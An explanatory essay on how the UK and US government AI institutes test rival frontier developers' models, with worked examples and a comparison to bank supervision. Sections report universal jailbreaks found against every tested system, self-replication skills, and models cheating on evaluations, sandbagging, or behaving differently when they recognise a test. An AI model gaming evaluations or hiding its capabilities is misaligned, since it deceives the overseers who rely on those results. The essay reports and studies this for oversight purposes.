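# When One Government Evaluator Tests Every Frontier AI Developer: The Value and Risks of the Comparative Picture

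## How government institutes came to test every leading developer's models

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known of these frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Since late 2023 the British government has run the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests such companies' models. The United States followed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Both institutes often test models before public release and work with several rival companies at once, so each holds test results for competing companies' models, including some that are unreleased.

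### What an evaluation is

The tests are called evaluations, which the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, defined in an early statement of its method as assessments of an advanced AI system's capabilities. It listed four techniques. Automated assessments ask a model a fixed set of questions and score the answers. They cover many topics in little depth, and testers use them to decide where to look harder. In red-teaming, experts in a field probe the model for dangerous abilities and try to get round its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Human uplift studies measure how much more a person with bad intentions could do with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. Agent evaluations give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a longer task to complete with little supervision.

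AISI's early work shows how much a result depends on the comparison behind it. Its researchers tested language models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. With the security firm Trail of Bits, they broke a cyber-attack into separate tasks and compared the models' performance with that of experts. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of those tasks, but they relied on the experts' judgement because nobody had measured how people did without a model. With another firm, Faculty AI, they tested safeguards and found that basic prompting bypassed them immediately. Comparing developers' systems was also part of the method from the start, and AISI described its question sets as a way to assess how answers differ across models.

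AISI does not certify any system or label it "safe". It gives developers feedback without guaranteeing that it is accurate, and the developers decide whether to release their models.

### Why one body tests competitors

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives three reasons for the state to test AI models. Developers test their own models, but to no common standard of quality. Most of that testing happens inside the companies, where outsiders cannot verify it. Some tests also concern national security and require very sensitive knowledge.

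The national-security argument is the strongest. Independent groups can do much to address uneven standards and unverifiable claims, and AISI drew on several of them (METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research) for the demonstrations at its launch. But a private group would probably find it much harder to test whether a model helps with a chemical weapon, because the tester has to know which answers would really help.

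None of this requires that a single institute test every company. That came about for more practical reasons, including the work of building a test. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI took five months to design, build and secure a simulated company network for one cyber test, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then solved in just over five hours. AISI plans to run other companies' models on it too. Using such a test for only one developer would waste most of the work.

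Skilled staff are also scarce. AISI had two dozen researchers in February 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it pays less than the private sector. Because it could not evaluate every model on the market, it chose models by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be. Selecting on these criteria leads to the flagship models of a few competing developers.

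Ministers also observed in the founding paper that competition rules and intellectual property concerns limit what AI firms can tell one another. They proposed the institute as a "trusted intermediary" that could pass on information where appropriate. From the beginning, then, the government presented it as a benefit that one body would know things about each firm that the other firms did not.

### The British institute

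AISI grew out of a government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, described the institute as the taskforce's more permanent form. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October 2023, and its founding paper came out on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Before the summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the institute pre-release access to their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*.

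Ministers set the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They gave it three functions, none of them regulatory: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between government, companies, academics and the public.

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from the spring of 2024, covers tests of publicly available models. The tests measured the models' abilities in cyber security, chemistry and biology, how far they could act autonomously, and how well their safeguards held. In a later post, the institute said it had also run several tests before deployment. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025. In December of that year, it reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had tested over 30 models since November 2023. Until then,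 staff had shared their results mainly within government and with the companies, but the trends report gave the public a selection of them in aggregate.

### The American institute

The American institute has had a less settled history. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British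 counterpart.

Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary under President Trump, turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he kept the voluntary agreements and directed testing at "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI was to be industry's primary point of contact in government. It was also to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international AI competition, which makes comparison an official task. Lutnick also gave it the duty of guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments, which is in tension with testing American companies' products impartially.

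On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presented them as building on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The trade publication MeriTalk identified these as the 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. That made five developers under agreement, and neither of NIST's announcements names Meta.

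By the same date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This figure is not directly comparable with AISI's 30 models, because CAISI counted evaluations and one model can go through several. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISI was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

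### What an evaluator receives

Pre-release access means an evaluator can use a model before the public can. The developer ordinarily keeps the model on its own computers, and the testers send it queries or tasks through an interface. Some outside reviewers get no access before release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 working days. A short window leaves little time for tests designed for a particular model.

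Evaluators often test versions of a model that the public will never use. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to help with a cyber-attack, the tester can't tell whether it could have carried out the attack, so removing the refusals lets the tester measure that capability. The capability matters even for a well-guarded product, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested. AISI also ran the simulated-network test on OpenAI's models with reduced or removed safeguards, and described the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. However, the network had no human defenders, so the task was in that respect easier than a real attack.

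Developers hold technical discussions with the institutes as well as giving them the model. The institutes report weaknesses to the developer, who can fix them before or after launch. The May 2026 agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, whereas Lutnick had mentioned only unclassified evaluations in his statement a year earlier. In a classified setting, evaluators can use secret test questions.

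Developers usually give outside evaluators only partial information, if any, about their training data, model design, internal test results and the exact workings of their safety measures. They ordinarily keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to themselves. This material would help evaluators interpret scores and check companies' claims about their safeguards, but companies have reason to be careful, since a leak would reveal to rivals the design choices on which they compete. AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential, to prevent manipulation of the tests. An institute in this position learns a good deal about what each model can do but much less about how the developer built it.

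### Who else in government sees the results

In the United States, test results can reach agencies well outside the Commerce Department. The institute chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it announced in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members. The Defense Department joined together with the National Security Agency, which belongs to it, and Homeland Security joined together with its cybersecurity agency. The other members were the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department, which brought in ten national laboratories. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies.

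Taskforce members develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments. Under the 2026 agreements, evaluators from across government may also take part in CAISI's testing and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST has not said whether every member sees every company's results. This matters because members have other dealings with these companies. MeriTalk, for example, noted recent Pentagon deals with major technology firms in its report on the May agreements. Results may also go beyond the agencies, since former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff have more recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

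In Britain, the group that sees the findings looks similar on paper. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its findings in its dealings with companies, national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science agencies. It can also share some material with its American counterpart under an April 2024 agreement, in which the two undertook to test models jointly and to share research insights and model access.

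### Voluntary access, and the European exception

All of this depends on the developers' consent. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and only legislation could change that. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in AISI's parent department, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute tests "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A year later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning of a "dangerous tipping point", but in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* he still only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

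An institute that relies on developers' goodwill can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work. AISI lost its early access for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, after the White House asked developers to let American agencies finish their reviews first.

The American agreements are voluntary too, and some of the rules around them are not public. A classified threshold of cyber capability determines which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

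In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

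Such a power removes the need for companies' consent, but it does not replace the early access that AISI and CAISI have. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, whereas companies give the two institutes that access voluntarily. Companies can withdraw it, and might do so if they were unsure what would happen to the results once shared.

Each agreement is between one company and one institute, and its terms concern that company's models. No developer agreed to be compared with its rivals, but an institute that has run the same test on two companies' models can compare their results.

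## What the comparative picture contains and why no developer can build it

The comparative picture is what an evaluator knows from running the same tests on several developers' models, including unreleased ones. The evaluator can rank the models and measure how fast the industry as a whole is improving. It can tell which weaknesses appear in every company's models and which belong to one company. Pre-release access lets it measure how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones. It can also repeat tests that a developer has already run to learn how far to trust that developer's own testing.

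A developer knows its own models much better than any institute does, since it has the weights, the training data and months of internal results. But it ordinarily has access only to the public versions of its rivals' models, after release and with the safeguards on. This is a serious handicap when assessing dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with leading American models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Any company could run ExploitBench on a competitor's product, but it would have to do so with the competitor's safeguards on, and refusals could affect the results. The institutes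 ran the American models with system-level safeguards disabled.

In one exercise, the AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. No company could arrange that for its rivals' models without those rivals' consent.

### When a common test changes the order

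Suppose three labs each publish a score for their model's hacking ability, each using its own test. An evaluator then gives all three models the same test.

| Lab | Score on the lab's own test | Score on the common test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 38 |
| C | 50 | 52 |

B ranks first and C last in the published figures, but the common test reverses their positions. This can happen without anyone cheating or making a mistake. B's questions may be easier than C's, or B may allow its model ten attempts at each task while C allows one. People who have only the three published numbers, including the labs, cannot tell that the ranking is wrong. The error matters most for C, which may think its model is the least dangerous of the three and protect it less than it should.

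The results also suggest that B's own test was a good deal easier than C's, since B's score fell by 22 points on the common test and C's rose by 2. However, B may know how to get more out of its model than the evaluator does. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator would have to rerun the common test with B's set-up, which B would have to hand over.

The ranking's reliability depends partly on the length of the test. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the evaluator cannot tell A and B apart, and even C's 12-point lead over A is only suggestive. With 400 questions, C's lead is more than three times its standard error, but the gap between A and B still cannot be distinguished from noise. Real tests can be even shorter. The UK AISI and CAISI assessment gave Kimi K3's overall cyber rating a wider margin of error than any other model's, because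 the rating came only from ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

### Telling a shared flaw from a local one

Suppose a lab discovers a way to make its model help with a request that the model should refuse. The lab wants to know whether the flaw is its own mistake or is shared across the industry, perhaps because every company trains its models in similar ways. Before seeing any evidence, the lab puts the chance of an industry-wide flaw at 20%. Each lab has the flaw with probability 0.9 if it is industry-wide and 0.1 if it is not.

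The calculation is easiest in odds, and the prior odds are 1 to 4. Each lab that has the flaw multiplies the odds by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), and each lab that lacks it divides them by 9. The first lab has evidence only from its own model, so it arrives at odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. An evaluator that checks five labs can update the odds five times.

| Labs with the flaw, out of five | Odds that it is industry-wide | Probability |
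|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2,916 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 1 to 36 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 4 | 729 to 4 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 59,049 to 4 | 99.99% |

If all five labs have the flaw, the evaluator is almost certain that it is shared, and if only one has it, the evaluator is almost certain that it is not. The first lab would be 69% confident that the flaw is shared in both cases. If three of the five labs have it, the evaluator is also 69% confident.

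Most of the gain comes from learning about the first rival. The first lab's estimate would rise to 95% if it learned that the rival had the flaw too, and fall back to 20% if it learned that the rival did not. Companies could therefore get much of this gain by telling each other about flaws, if competition did not discourage it.

The near-certainty in the last row also depends on a sound test. If there is a 1% chance that a fault in the evaluator's method makes every model appear to have the flaw, a result of five out of five gives about 94%, because a faulty test is then the most likely alternative explanation. Having one body do all the testing therefore has a disadvantage, since five labs using five separate methods would not share that fault.

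### What leaderboards, system cards and mutual tests lack

Public leaderboards also rank many companies' models on common tests, and anybody can check them. But they cover models that are already available, usually in their ordinary public form, and companies know which tests count. Chowdhury and Kumar argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that leaderboards encourage companies to choose favourable tests and train towards them, and that a leaked benchmark becomes meaningless because developers can train on the questions. AISI avoids some of these problems by keeping its methods secret, but this also prevents outsiders from checking its questions.

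A system card, or model report, is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. It can cover work that no outsider could do, but each developer picks its own tests and decides what to disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports of that spring, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a reporting standard called STREAM. Each contained useful details that the other two left out. A reader can't reliably compare three such documents, just as they can't reliably compare the three published scores in the first example. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, is more critical, and its author doubts that the results much affect what companies do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose contributors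 come from more than two dozen organisations, similarly concludes that outsiders have no reliable way to check safety claims in general.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed by agreement, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic reported that every model it studied, including its own, showed some sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), except o3. This is close to the two-lab case above, and a finding about both companies is much more useful than a finding about one.

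The exercise still fell well short of the comparative picture. It involved only two companies and left out their unreleased models. Each company brought its own tests, knew its own models better than the other's, and had a commercial interest in how the comparison came out. The exercise also happened only once, so it could not measure a rate of progress.

Private evaluators come closer than developers to building a comparative picture. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Four of those companies supplied non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish the report without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI. So bodies other than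 governments can hold a comparative picture, although a government has an advantage on subjects where the test questions are secret.

Private arrangements have weak points too. The GovAI paper warns that some let the developer withdraw before publication, in which case the public may learn only that a review took place. METR also removed some supporting context from its report without marking each omission. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that private verifiers share the failures that recur across their evaluations, anonymized and aggregated. That would spread knowledge of shared flaws but leave out the ranking.

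### What AISI's tests have shown

The fullest public account of the comparative picture is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released between 2022 and October 2025. Unless a chart states otherwise, AISI ran each task ten times per model. It plotted the best result so far at each date, so a line rises when any company makes an advance, whereas a single developer's record changes only when that developer has a new model. The report shows the rate of progress and the weaknesses that models share, but not how developers rank. AISI labelled no models or companies and wrote that it did not intend to compare them.

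Models improved quickly in every field tested. In late 2023 they completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which are meant for someone with one to three years of professional experience. By 2025 the best models completed 50% on average, and AISI had tested the first model to finish any expert-level task. Success on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

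AISI wrote over 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models did worse than these experts on biology in 2022, but by 2025 they had beaten the experts' score by about 60%. In a separate study, AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. Writing feasible instructions is easier than carrying them out in a laboratory.

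AISI also measured skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models still did poorly on the later stages, where they had to install the copy and keep it running. A capability that two models share is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

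The findings on safeguards are the clearest example of a shared weakness. AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. This is the same pattern as in the last row of the second table, but with a much larger sample. A faulty method is less of a concern than usual here because a working attack directly proves the flaw.

The same work produced an obvious ranking. Experts needed ten minutes and a publicly known trick to get answers about biological misuse from one model, but over seven hours and a newly invented attack to get them from another released six months later. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (capability accounted for about 10% of the variation), and attributed the differences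 mainly to the effort and resources companies had put into defences. AISI published this judgement about particular companies with their names removed, though the charts may still reveal which companies they are.

A developer with only its own results would have misjudged the state of safeguards across the industry. The company with strong defences might have believed that safeguards were improving quickly everywhere, and the one with weak defences might have thought that ten minutes was normal.

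An institute that tests a company's next model can also check whether the company fixed what the institute found in the previous one, which the public usually cannot do. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and his co-authors, examines 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and independent groups from March 2023 to August 2026. It identifies 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) it found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company. That figure is limited to public evidence and shows little about how often companies ignore findings, because they may have made repairs without announcing them, particularly where an institute reported the weakness in private. The institutes are among the few who could tell which findings led to unannounced repairs and which were ignored.

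### How fast, and how far behind

AISI sharply revised its estimate of progress in cyber skills in 2026. It measures these skills by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a human expert would take. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its "narrow cyber suite" and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then used the models' success rates to calculate how long a task each could complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

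In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, a figure it had described in the Trends Report as an upper bound. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one.

Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. The suite has no harder tasks, so AISI cannot use it to find the models' limits. AISI declined to say whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Two competing companies made the jump at about the same time, which is some evidence of a faster trend, though two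 models are a small sample.

The 4.7-month figure holds up fairly well. When AISI left out any single model, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a private evaluator, give 4.2 months on software tasks, which overlap with hacking but are broader. Of the five parts of the picture, this rate is the one outsiders can most easily reproduce. The estimates are weakest at the top of the scale, where they depend on six tasks for which AISI has few timings from human experts.

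Two months later, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading closed ones. The gap matters for security because a company can monitor users of a closed model or withdraw it, but nobody can do that with a downloaded copy. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. The open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI repeated the comparison with 20 times the computing allowance and its full set of 96 tasks.

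The other half of the estimate comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI thinks the attack would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it just under seven months behind. From both halves, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally through most of 2025.

The range describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes open-weight models in general. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the leading closed model at the time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and because a model can stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan. Its comparison also stops before Mythos Preview and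 GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that open models might not match those models' jumps on the same schedule.

In a later test, in July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 and well behind the best American models at 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The gap on the hardest steps was therefore much wider than an overall score would suggest.

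None of these publications establishes how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones. The Trends Report dates models by their public release, even where AISI tested them earlier. The May 2026 post gives one glimpse of the gap. After reporting on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the model under the same name, and its results changed the estimate of what the best models could do. The newer version solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

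### How accurate the picture is

Some errors affect all models in roughly the same way and may leave their ranking intact. For instance, AISI's simulated networks lack defenders, which makes the attack easier for every model. More generally, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to show that results mean much beyond the specific settings tested. Several other errors affect one company more than another, and these are worse for a comparison.

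The largest may be unequal effort in elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Much depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and breaks up its tasks. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. If the evaluator in the first example had done this for lab A but not for lab C, A's score would have risen from 40 to about 50, close to C's 52. According to the appendix of the Trends Report, AISI does not always build such scaffolds, often has no access to fine-tuning (further training of a model on chosen examples), and does not use the maximum computing power, so it may underestimate the best that models can do.

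Equal treatment does not fully solve this. For its time horizon estimates, AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, which makes results comparable over the years. But AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits, so the same limit holds back new models more than old ones. In a later post, AISI reported that raising the limit changes both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. An evaluator has to choose between testing all models alike and testing each at its best, and the two choices can produce different rankings.

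AISI also found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some runs. Its July 2026 report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, covers tasks in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a system, within set rules. Cheating means breaking those rules to take a shortcut, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI used another language model to flag such attempts in the records of the test runs, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

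Undetected cheating could easily change a ranking. If lab A's model had cheated undetected in 14% of runs, all of which it would otherwise have failed, its score would have risen from 40% to 54%, putting it ahead of lab C. Cheating rates also differ between companies, so the distortion would not cancel out. AISI found that the rates do not rise or fall with capability and thinks they depend on how each company trains its models.

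AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. But its reviewers can catch only the cheating they recognise. Asking the models is little help, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. CAISI has found the same behaviour and built a tool to search its old test records for it. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

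A model could also distort the results in the opposite direction by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 records for models that reasoned openly about underperforming and found none. In a few cases, however, a model recognised that it was in a test and behaved differently. The search would also have missed a model that did not write down its intentions.

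Companies also differ in how much access they give the evaluator. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of whether models reason about cheating because it did not have full access to their reasoning. The institutes ran only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Testers will probably find more when they have more time with a model, so a company that gives them longer may look worse.

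Timing also limits the picture. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The firm, which tests AI models and has an interest in deeper access, argues that some of the worst risks can arise months earlier, when a company uses the model internally. The GovAI paper agrees that external tests have mostly missed how developers use and govern their own models. An institute can therefore have an accurate ranking of products and still know little about which company is the most careful internally.

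Finally, the picture includes only the companies that take part. Companies with weak models or poor safeguards have more reason to stay away or delay, so the gaps are unlikely to be random. AISI found that all five models tried to cheat, but they all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the assumptions of the second example, finding a flaw in two labs out of two would support 95% confidence that it is industry-wide, compared with 99.99% for five out of five. The result would give no information about how the missing companies compare.

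## Horizontal reviews in bank supervision

Bank supervisors have been comparing competing firms for much longer than AI evaluators have. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the parent companies of American banks. Its examiners often conduct horizontal reviews of the largest ones, studying one subject at several firms at the same time with a common method. A firm-specific examination covers one bank's own business and problems.

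The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, a chapter of a 2019 report, explains that horizontal reviews let officials judge firms consistently, spot risks that several firms share, and see how risky one firm is relative to the others. An evaluator with test results from five AI developers can do much the same. The Federal Reserve has had many more years to learn the benefits and risks of such comparisons.

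### How a review works

Each year supervisors choose subjects for review by looking for new risks and for areas where firms seem weak or may be breaking the rules. In 2019, the subjects for the largest banks included cash-flow forecasting, board effectiveness and resilience to cyber-attacks. For other large banks, they included the use of artificial intelligence to detect fraud and money laundering.

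The examiners then ask every firm in the review for the same documents and data. If each bank chose what to send, the answers would not be directly comparable, just as AI developers' system cards are not. For the annual stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a severe recession, the banks report their loans and securities on a standard form.

The Federal Reserve can staff a review by sending one central team to every firm or by having the examiners who already supervise each firm follow a common work programme. A central team applies the same judgement to every bank but knows each one less well. The regular examiners know their own bank, but they may be stricter or more lenient than their colleagues elsewhere.

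Senior officials therefore compare the findings across banks, so that those with the same weakness receive the same criticism. Each bank then receives feedback on its own practices. If the examiners find a serious deficiency, they issue a confidential written finding that requires the bank to fix it. This is called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent.

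Suppose five banks estimate how much of their deposits they would lose in the first month of a crisis. Four of them assume between 8% and 11%, and Bank E assumes 3%, explaining that its customers are unusually loyal. Examiners who work only at Bank E can test that explanation, but they have no other bank's figure to compare it with. A team that has seen all five estimates can ask what is different about Bank E's customers. If nothing is different, the bank probably holds too little cash. But if Bank E has more small savers with insured deposits, who have less reason to withdraw their money, 3% could be right. The comparison helps examiners decide what to investigate, but they still have to find out whether the bank is wrong.

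### The 2009 stress test

The best-known comparison of this kind took place in early 2009, when investors feared that some of the largest American banks would not survive a deeper recession. The Federal Reserve and the other federal bank supervisors responded with a stress test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program. It covered the 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held about two-thirds of the US banking system's assets. It tested whether each firm had enough capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

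All 19 firms estimated their losses for 2009 and 2010 under the same two economic scenarios. In the worse one, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. The supervisors gave the firms a range of loss rates for each type of loan, and a firm that wanted to use lower rates had to justify them. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists then checked the estimates, and some teams followed one type of asset across all the firms. Every firm had to have enough capital to end 2010, even in the worse scenario, with top-quality ("Tier 1") capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and common equity of at least 4%.

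On 7 May 2009 the supervisors published the results firm by firm. They estimated combined losses in the worse scenario at about $600 billion and told ten of the firms to add a total of $74.6 billion of capital. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion, the car-loan company GMAC $11.5 billion and Citigroup $5.5 billion. Nine firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, needed none.

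Examination results are ordinarily secret. In their published overview, the supervisors explained that they had made an exception because greater clarity about the process and the findings would reduce uncertainty and restore confidence. Publishing only an average would have done little to achieve this, because investors wanted to know which banks were weak and, without names, could have gone on suspecting all 19. Naming weak banks was also safer because the Treasury had promised capital to any of the 19 that could not raise it privately. All of the ten firms except GMAC closed their capital gaps without new Treasury money.

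Three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, later studied how bank shares moved around the announcement. They found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and that shares did worse at banks whose gap was larger than expected. The exercise therefore produced information the market lacked, so a trader or competitor who saw such results early could profit from them.

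### The programme for the largest banks

In 2010 the Federal Reserve set up a permanent programme for the largest firms under the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC). *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes how it worked. The programme followed a review that the New York Fed had commissioned in 2009. The review's author later told Congress that the New York Fed had not strictly enforced its requirements because it deferred to the firms it supervised. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry's interests at the public's expense.

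The programme covered 13 firms in 2017. Twelve regional Reserve Banks carry out the Federal Reserve's supervision under a Board of Governors in Washington. Four of them supervised the 13 firms, with New York responsible for nine. Each firm had a dedicated team of examiners, and horizontal teams each examined one subject across firms. An Operating Committee of senior officials from the Board and the Reserve Banks approved every team's annual plan. A subcommittee, the Vetting Committee, reviewed important results and tried to keep judgements consistent.

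At the end of the year, a firm's dedicated team combined the horizontal and firm-specific findings into one assessment and recommended a rating, which the Operating Committee had to approve. Requiring this approval made ratings more comparable and reduced the risk of capture, since a bank that had won over the examiners who worked with it every day would still have to persuade officials who had seen its competitors.

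Three horizontal reviews took place every year, one each on whether banks had enough capital, whether they had enough cash and other liquid assets, and whether they could recover from severe trouble or close in an orderly way. The Operating Committee could add others, as it had for cyber-security and the banks' risk models. In 2018, nearly half of the examinations at LISCC firms were horizontal, compared with under a quarter at the next tier of large banks.

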